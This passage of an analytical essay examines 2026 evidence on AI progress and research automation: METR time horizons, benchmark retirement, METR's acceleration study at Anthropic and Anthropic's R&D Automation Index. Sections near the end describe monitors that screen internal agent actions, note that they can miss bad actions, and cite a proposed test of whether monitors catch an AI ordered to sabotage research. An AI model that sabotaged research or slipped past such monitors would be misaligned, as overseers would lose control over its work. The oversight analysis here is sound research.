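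| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam, and its October figure happens to match his. But in the same data the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is close to METR's pace. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are crude, especially the 80% figures, which lie more than three doublings below the nearest data.

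Which success rate matters depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who checks every result can get a lot out of an agent that succeeds half the time, if checking is quick. Someone who wants to leave agents alone to build the next model needs a success rate far above 80%, because errors accumulate. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time.

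Workplace data have a different flaw as a measure of progress, because the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If staff assign equal numbers of both, the overall success rate is 52%. If they come to trust the agents and assign coding tasks 70% of the time, it falls to 41%, even though the agents are just as good. METR's suite doesn't have this problem, because every model gets the same tasks.

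Anthropic's models are largely missing from Naam's comparison. He complains that the company hasn't published comparable data and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Retiring a test without losing the trend

METR's old suite was one of several prominent tests that stopped being useful in 2026. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February, and Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September. These two tests failed for different reasons, and neither decision means that progress stopped or that people stopped tracking it.

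SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. According to Time's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. At that rate the score would have reached 100% in another five months, so its growth had to slow even if the models kept improving just as fast. OpenAI argued for dropping the benchmark on the grounds that its scores no longer measured coding ability. Models had seen some of it during training, and many of the problems they still failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

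Those faults affect the old scores too. If a model had memorised some of the answers, its score was too high, so part of the historical rise may not be progress. Developers still measure coding with other tests, such as Terminal-Bench, but subtracting a SWE-bench score from a Terminal-Bench score doesn't give a rate of progress.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has little room left for higher scores. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) noted that leading scores on the whole test rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was only about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The high score is good evidence that Astra is better at these problems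 than its predecessors, but it leaves no room to measure improvement in its successors.

The early score of 5% and the later score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 launched with 50 problems, but Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath and published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The correction can't explain much of a rise that large, but it could easily distort a smaller one.

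The best way to preserve a trend is to run the same models on the old test and the new one before dropping the old one. METR partly did this in January 2026, when it replaced its first suite. It retested models from 2023 onwards but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so METR (2026) combined the old estimates for those three with the new ones for later models. The combined series had the same doubling time as the original, 196 days, although a straight line fitted it slightly less well.

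The overlap between two test suites has to include models that neither suite is too easy for. Suppose an old suite gives one model a horizon of 4 hours and a newer model 8, and a new suite gives them 5 and 10. The new suite's figures are 25% higher, but the horizon doubles on both, so a tracker can divide the new figures by 1.25 and continue the old chart. If the only model tested on both suites is Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours" on the old one, the tracker can't calculate that ratio because the old figure is only a lower bound.

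## METR's study of acceleration inside Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea of overlap to many benchmarks at once, so no single benchmark has to cover the whole history of AI. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It concluded that the speedup was probably mostly due to AI. The first conclusion depends on how such an index works, and both depend on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen in full.

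### How one model can link two tests

Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope is steep when its problems are about equally hard, because models then go from solving few to solving most within a few points of capability.

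Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This method can put two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

For example, suppose model X was tested only on benchmark A, model Z only on the harder benchmark B, and model Y on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix Y's capability at 140 and both slopes at 0.2.

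| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | | 129.0 |
| Y | 90% | 20% | 140.0 |
| Z | | 80% | 153.9 |

Y solves 90% of A, so its capability is $\ln(0.9/0.1)/0.2 \approx 11$ points above A's difficulty, and A's difficulty is therefore 129. X solves half of A, so its capability is also 129. Y solves 20% of B, so its capability is 6.9 points below B's difficulty, while Z solves 80% and is 6.9 points above it. Z is therefore nearly 25 points more capable than X.

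If the three models came out a year apart, capability rose by 11.0 points in the first year and 13.9 in the second, an acceleration of 26%. If someone then reruns Y on B with a better harness and gets 30% instead of 20%, B must be easier than it seemed. Its difficulty falls to 144.2 and Z's capability falls to 151.2, although nobody has retested Z. The second year's gain is now 11.2 points, and the acceleration almost disappears.

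Epoch AI's index uses far more models and benchmarks than this, so one changed score matters less. But old scores still move for the same reason whenever Epoch re-estimates the index with new models or corrected results. They also move because Epoch keeps a fixed 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new evidence would bring those two closer together, the gaps between all the other models grow instead.

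The ratio of two rates stays the same when the whole scale is stretched, because both rates stretch equally. But an error in the hardest benchmarks changes the ratio, and the newest models' scores depend mostly on those benchmarks.

Epoch's current method is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty jointly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as advantages of this method. Direct comparisons matter for rates of progress because the difference between two models' scores can be more certain than either score. For example, if benchmark B turns out to be easier than expected, the scores of all the models that took it drop.

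### Was Mythos a jump or a new trend?

In the spring of 2026, the best public evidence of acceleration concerned 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Epoch had dated the change on its own index to April 2024, when the rate rose by 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

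Anthropic's Mythos Preview then raised the question of whether progress was speeding up again. Anthropic and Epoch had different indexes, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model does by itself), while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. He recommended watching Anthropic's index most closely because he thought coding agents mattered more for starting a loop in which AI improves AI.

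Mythos could have been a one-off jump or part of a faster trend, and one model wasn't enough to tell which. If the old rate was 15 points a year, doubling it in October 2025 would lead to the same score in April 2026 as keeping the old rate and adding a single jump of 7.5 points that month.

| Date | Points above the old trend if the rate doubled | Points above the old trend if there was one jump |
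|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.75 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| July 2026 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 7.5 |

The two explanations predict the same score in April. By July their predictions differ by 3.75 points, not much more than the margin of about three points on either side of Epoch's estimate for Claude Fable 5. The predictions don't differ clearly until the autumn, when some of the models that could show which explanation is right were still available only inside Anthropic.

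### Eleven weeks at the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the assessment on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

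thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on how efficiently it trained them. METR also saw how much computing power went into training in different domains, how many people worked there, and which members of staff were behind particular advances. There were records of code written and money spent on running AI agents, as well as surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring acceleration met METR frequently. Anthropic denied a few requests, and the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics.

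METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and much of AI progress comes from using more computing power. METR reasoned that overall progress would probably speed up a lot only if some other input grew remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The main calculation compares the slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 with its slope before:

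$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points per year since October 2025}}{\text{points per year before October 2025}}$$

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

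The confidence interval covers random error in the scores under METR's chosen method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Based on all the evidence, including some that isn't public, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about the answer.

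### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September, and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it had data from models Anthropic hadn't released.

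| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The first row is a lower limit, and METR's interval easily includes the second, so the first three rows don't show that acceleration kept rising through the autumn.

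Anthropic gave METR codenames for the new models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 2 had therefore existed for at least three months when METR published. At 29 points a year, that is enough time to gain seven or eight points.

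The public was probably not far behind Anthropic's internal models. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models. dprkay takes each pair to be two checkpoints of one pretrained model. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. An unreleased model can therefore stay secret for months while the public uses a model nearly as good. Model 4 scored very well and has no public counterpart of this kind, and dprkay assumes that it belongs to the larger Mythos family.

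The new models matter mainly because they extend the period over which METR can measure the recent slope. If five models are spread evenly over a year and each score has a standard error of two points, a measured rate of 29 points a year has a 95% range of 24 to 34. If the same five models cover only half a year, the range is 19 to 39. Dividing by the old rate of about 15 points a year gives an estimated acceleration of 1.6 to 2.2 times with a year of models and 1.2 to 2.5 times with half a year.

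The internal models on the chart also help settle the argument about Mythos. With them included, METR, like thezvi, rejected the idea that there had been only a single jump.

A jump combined with faster progress is harder to rule out. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, such as with only public models or only the Opus family. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic made two years' progress in one, but part of it was a single gain that won't recur every year, and its current rate is 1.63 times the old one rather than 1.9.

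thezvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that you can see the acceleration only if you count the internal models. That seems too strong. Anthropic had already reported 1.7 times before METR added the newest models, and the slope also rises on Epoch's public index in late 2025. The internal models make a second jump-free explanation much more plausible than it was in the spring, but they didn't create the acceleration on the chart.

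### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out one other possible cause, looked for signs of others, and then judged, without a formula, how much of the acceleration was left to attribute to AI.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so it ruled that out as a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic did keep using more compute to train its models, which helps explain why they improved at all. But if training compute quadruples every year both before and after October 2025, it adds about the same to capability each year and can't explain why the slope doubled. Compute for experiments is a separate input, though, and a company that can run more experiments may find better methods without any extra help from AI.

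The more direct evidence came from Anthropic's staff. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and METR heard that AI mostly assisted human researchers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find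 it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Even if the answers of 12 were honest, the company's speed-up could be much smaller. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If AI made the same 55% only six times faster, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Individuals' reported productivity could therefore double, from 6 to 12, while the company sped up by about a tenth.

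The 80% applies to the increase in the rate. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without that additional help would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the rate by $2/1.2 \approx 1.67$. The same calculation gives very different answers across METR's range:

| Total acceleration | AI's multiplier if it explains 50% | If it explains 80% | If it explains 100% |
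|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

METR says a majority is likely, so the 50% column is near the low end of what it considers probable. The public evidence is consistent with most of the table.

### The possibility that Anthropic was catching up

A high ratio can come from a fast recent rate or a slow earlier one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for a company like Anthropic was 20 points a year, the recent rate of 29 would be 1.45 times the normal rate, compared with 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate.

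After METR published its study, the blogger nostalgebraist developed this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The industry's speed-up on Epoch's index in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's slope didn't change then. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and from the sparse data this change looks much like OpenAI's earlier one, with a straight line before the break and a steeper one after it.

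So perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year late. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of progress once, which is different from the whole industry doubling its rate twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024.

The estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, fits this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two reasons for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. One is that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and make 1.9 an overestimate. The other is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would not make 1.9 an overestimate.

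METR partly agrees with the objection. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but its claim is that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If the slope has been steady since the break, though, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. With invented numbers, AI might have added 0.3 to the old rate in December 2025 and 0.7 in October 2026, while reasoning training's contribution fell from 0.6 to 0.2, leaving the total at 0.9.

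That would be a coincidence, though not an absurd one. A new training method can bring large gains for a year and then stop producing them. On a chart of total capability, this can't be distinguished from a lasting improvement in training made without help from AI, because both produce the same line. Internal records of where each advance came from could help, and METR saw such records. METR also reports signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Those signs would count against a single late doubling if outsiders could examine them.

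If Anthropic was catching up, its rate of progress should settle or fall. If AI is driving the acceleration and keeps getting better at research, the rate should rise again, unless something else becomes a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident in that finding either.

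### Tasks that are easy to mark

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much. The weak evaluation designs in METR's later tests of public models somewhat support this doubt. Anthropic may have become faster mainly at what its index measures.

There is some reason to expect an error in the other direction. METR says growth on Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It also might have given too little weight to the automation of further research tasks. These possibilities don't cancel out the concerns about easy grading and a slow baseline, because nobody knows how large any of these errors are.

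Well-specified tasks are still an important part of building better coding models. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on these tasks, that would matter even if they chose research directions no better than before, but it wouldn't show that every ability was improving twice as fast.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

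Readers can therefore check some parts of the argument much better than others. dprkay redrew the chart and tried another trend line, but outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks or the data behind the 80%. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw the unpublished evidence, were unsure how to fit it together.

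Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster, adding to the risks METR worries about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks.

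His argument is reasonable for a new training method, but weaker for an overall figure, such as the share of progress METR attributes to AI each quarter, because that wouldn't teach a competitor how to do anything. Still, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company because its chief executive had called for slower progress two months earlier.

Outside access had already exposed a problem with the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of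 Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was true of that indicator by a margin of 0.03. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

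### A doubling of what?

thezvi reads METR's result as a speed-up of about two, several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison needs some care, because that scenario's progress multiplier covers only algorithms, while METR measured the growth in what finished models can do.

The scenario splits progress evenly between algorithms and computing power, so an overall speed-up of $F$ corresponds to a multiplier on algorithms of $m = 2F - 1$. If METR's whole doubling is attributed to AI, $m$ is 3, which OpenBrain reaches with Agent-2 in January 2027. If only the 80% attributed to AI is counted, $F$ is 1.67 and $m$ is 2.3, slightly above the scenario's multiplier for October 2026.

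The uncertainty is much larger than that lead. In the table of AI's possible contributions, the lowest multiplier, 1.13, corresponds to an $m$ of about 1.3, less than Agent-1 achieves in early 2026. The highest, 3, corresponds to an $m$ of 5, which OpenBrain passes between March and June 2027. The even split between algorithms and compute is also an assumption. If algorithms account for only a third of progress, an overall factor of 1.67 requires an $m$ of 3.

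The starting points also differ, because *AI 2027* compares research with AI to research without any, while METR compares October 2026 with a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI to write code. If that earlier use of AI had made progress 10% faster, AI's total effect on overall progress would be $1.67 \times 1.1 \approx 1.8$, and $m$ would be about 2.7.

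## Anthropic's index of how much research AI does

METR used the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving to estimate how much of that speed AI had probably caused. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had tried to measure AI's part in the research directly. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, and how independently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power.

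The index doesn't depend on version names because it rates work rather than models. A month's work is rated the same way whether staff used one model throughout or a new checkpoint every day. The index also includes work that staff did with unreleased models.

### From Slack messages to automation levels

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Anthropic used its own models to rate research tasks on Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions that matter for the results.

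| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI does all of it, with no human in the loop |

For example, a researcher might want to know whether a new filter for training data helps. At AL3, she has Claude write the filter, checks it, decides which model to train and goes through the results with Claude. At AL4, she asks Claude to find out whether the filter helps and monitors its progress. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem with the data, fix it, test the fix and put it into use without being asked.

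Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Excluding the 26% that Claude led, more than 64% was at AL3, where a person still directs Claude closely. Claude can write nearly all the code for a task directed this way, which is consistent with it having written over 80% of the company's merged code in May.

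METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, which it dates from October 2025. AI-led research can't have started that speed-up, because there was still hardly any in February, four months later. Closer collaboration between staff and Claude might have started it.

The share of work above a threshold is a poor guide to acceleration, though. If the independence with which Claude does tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, and the rater rounds each task to the nearest level, then an average of 3.18 puts 26% of tasks at AL4 or above and 91% at AL3 or above, much like the August results. An average of 2.3 puts 0.8% at AL4 or above, which fits February. The table assumes that the average rises by the same amount every two months.

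| Month | Average level | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2.30 | 1% |
| April | 2.59 | 3% |
| June | 2.89 | 11% |
| August | 3.18 | 26% |
| October | 3.47 | 48% |
| December | 3.77 | 70% |
| February | 4.06 | 87% |

Claude's independence grows at a constant rate here, but the share gains 3 points in the first two months and 22 in the two months after August, then grows more slowly as it approaches 100%. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that Claude's independence was growing faster over time. The rows after August aren't a forecast, and the bell curve is an assumption. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, but more months of data on the same share wouldn't prevent this mistake. The share at every level would help more, because someone tracking progress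 could then follow the average.

### Where the extra work piles up

Even a perfect measure of the share of research that AI does wouldn't show how fast research is moving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was producing much more code at Anthropic, human reviewers couldn't keep up and their work became the constraint.

An imaginary team writes 10 changes to its training software a week and has enough reviewers to check 12. Each change involves two tasks, writing and reviewing, and the team can use a change only after someone has reviewed it.

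| | Written per week | Reviewed per week | Usable per week | Share of tasks AI leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| AI writes, people review | 40 | 12 | 12 | 77% |
| AI writes, twice as many people review | 40 | 24 | 24 | 63% |
| AI writes and reviews | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100% |

When AI takes over the writing, the automated share rises from zero to 77%, but the team's output rises by only a fifth, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 28 a week. Hiring more reviewers then doubles output, while the automated share falls. In the last row, the automated share is 23 points higher than in the second row, and output is more than three times as high.

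Computing power can also be the limit. If every change needs a test run and the company's computers can run only 15 tests a week, full automation yields 15 usable changes a week instead of 40. The index would be 100% either way.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automating the last remaining human activity, such as choosing the direction of research, could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the figures. Anyone tracking progress therefore needs to know which tasks people still do, and how long the other work waits for people to finish them.

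### What the agents were doing, and what was blocked

In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Before an agent takes any action, an automated monitor checks it, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

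A second system checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people examine about one in every one to two million.

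The block rate is a share of decisions and the flag rate is a share of transcripts, each of which may contain many decisions, so the two can't be compared. The 100% coverage figure applies only to the agents on that platform. None of these numbers measures how much the monitor misses. Assuming every block was justified, the monitor missed about 2,400 bad decisions in August if it catches 90% of them, and about 21,000 if it catches half. The published rate is the same in both cases, and a falling rate could mean either better agents or a worse monitor.

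The compute figures come from a single week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes these as shares of the company's "computing resources" that went to safety monitoring. However, the figures cover more safety work than monitoring, and their denominators exclude computing power used to serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 3% of the total.

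Anthropic didn't report how much of its research compute went to AI-driven research, but the two percentages also imply that the share was at most about half that week. This assumes that AI-driven research is a part of all research, so the safety work within it can't exceed the safety work overall. The limit is only as precise as the rounded figures.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computers. A company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have a low percentage. One week of data can't show a trend, but Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements.

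### Fourteen other measures

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, proposed their own metrics in March 2026, six months before Anthropic's index. They wanted to track the effects of automation on oversight as well as its extent. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI's work for errors. Their central idea is the oversight gap:

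$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

Suppose AI writes 100 analyses a week, each needing an hour of checking, and staff spend 60 hours checking them, which leaves a gap of 40 hours. If the AI then produces 200 analyses and staff use the time they save on coding to raise their checking to 100 hours, the gap grows to 100 hours. But if the AI also becomes reliable enough that each analysis needs only half an hour of checking, the gap closes. Automation can therefore widen or narrow the gap. A company may also have the people and tools for more oversight but decide that it would take too long.

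| Type | What Chan and colleagues would track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; whether monitors catch an AI that has orders to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour; the compute needed to reach a fixed score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of oversight; incidents in which AI subverted research |
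| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of compute; capital share of spending; what AI may do without approval |

The sabotage test would supply what Anthropic's block rate lacks, an estimate of how many bad actions get past the monitor.

Researcher time is the closest of the fourteen to Anthropic's index. Software would monitor researchers' screens and classify their activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. A shift from coding and analysis towards directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation and would also show the reviewing bottleneck. The software wouldn't capture time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, or how tiring it is to check an AI's work for an hour. Staff may also dislike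 being monitored.

For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever staff approve, for example, a large training run or a product launch. Staff would tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people supervised it. The survey could capture influence that a count of tasks would miss, since one decision about a training run may matter more than a thousand small coding jobs. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may be reluctant to admit how much they relied on AI. Companies are also unlikely to publish the answers in detail, because they would reveal much of the company's strategy.

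Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing power among experiments, evaluation, the stages of training, running AI for its own staff, and running AI for customers. The useful comparison is between the last two. Suppose internal use grows from 10 units to 30 while customer use grows from 50 to 75. Internal use has doubled relative to customer use, from 20% to 40%, which suggests more automation. If both had tripled, the company might just have grown. Changes in customer demand can also affect the ratio. Competitors would learn a lot from the numbers if they were published.

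The capital share is easy to calculate from existing accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. As AI replaces human work, the share should rise. But if computing power becomes 50% more expensive, the share rises to 82% without any change in who does the research. A larger training run has a similar effect, so this measure works better alongside the distribution of compute.

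Most of the fourteen measures record automation that has already happened, so any warning might come too late to be useful. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to define their categories differently. Having several measures helps because they go wrong in different ways. If the AI-led share, the time spent on reviewing and internal compute all rose together, a change in the rating method would be an unlikely explanation.

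### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, and that no standard method exists. The evaluating model might credit Claude with work that a person guided in conversations missing from the records. It might also underrate Claude when a researcher writes "I ran the experiment" but an agent did most of the work.

If the rater had mistaken 10% of other work for AI-led work, February's share would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. February's share was low, so if the same model rated both months in the same way, a general habit of giving Claude too much credit can't account for most of August's 26%. But August must have had many more tasks near the border between AL3 and AL4, and a generous reading of those could still have inflated its share.

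The comparison is weaker if a newer model rated the later months. A new rater can change the score when the work hasn't changed, so the index needs to record the rater's version even if it doesn't need version names for the research. Anthropic could guard against this by having each new model rate the old records again. It could also ask people to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. A sample of 400 tasks would estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points, if the human raters agreed with each other.

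AI also helps with much of the other evidence on automation. Claude judged the suggestions in Anthropic's test of research judgement, and METR used Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to sort researchers' screen time and classify computing jobs. It's hard to see an alternative when the records run to tens of millions of transcripts a week. But people who check the AI's conclusions then have far more to check than they have time for, as the code reviewers do.

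Changes in the mix of tasks could distort the index, as they can OpenAI's success rates, even if the rater made no mistakes. Suppose Anthropic's staff had 100 tasks in February and Claude led one. By August, staff do the other 99 as before, while Claude also leads 34 new ones, perhaps small experiments that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any from a person. The extra experiments may be valuable, but readers could mistake the increase for Claude replacing human researchers. Economists handle a similar problem when measuring inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Anthropic could likewise report its index for a fixed set of February's tasks alongside the current mix.

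Anthropic also supplies all the data in the index. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University think tank, says that evidence on AI research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like this one. It isn't clear whether any bias would make the figures too high or too low. Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, according to ETV Bharat, and investors may like a high number. But Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company, which would make the figures much easier to trust.

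### The survey in the February risk report

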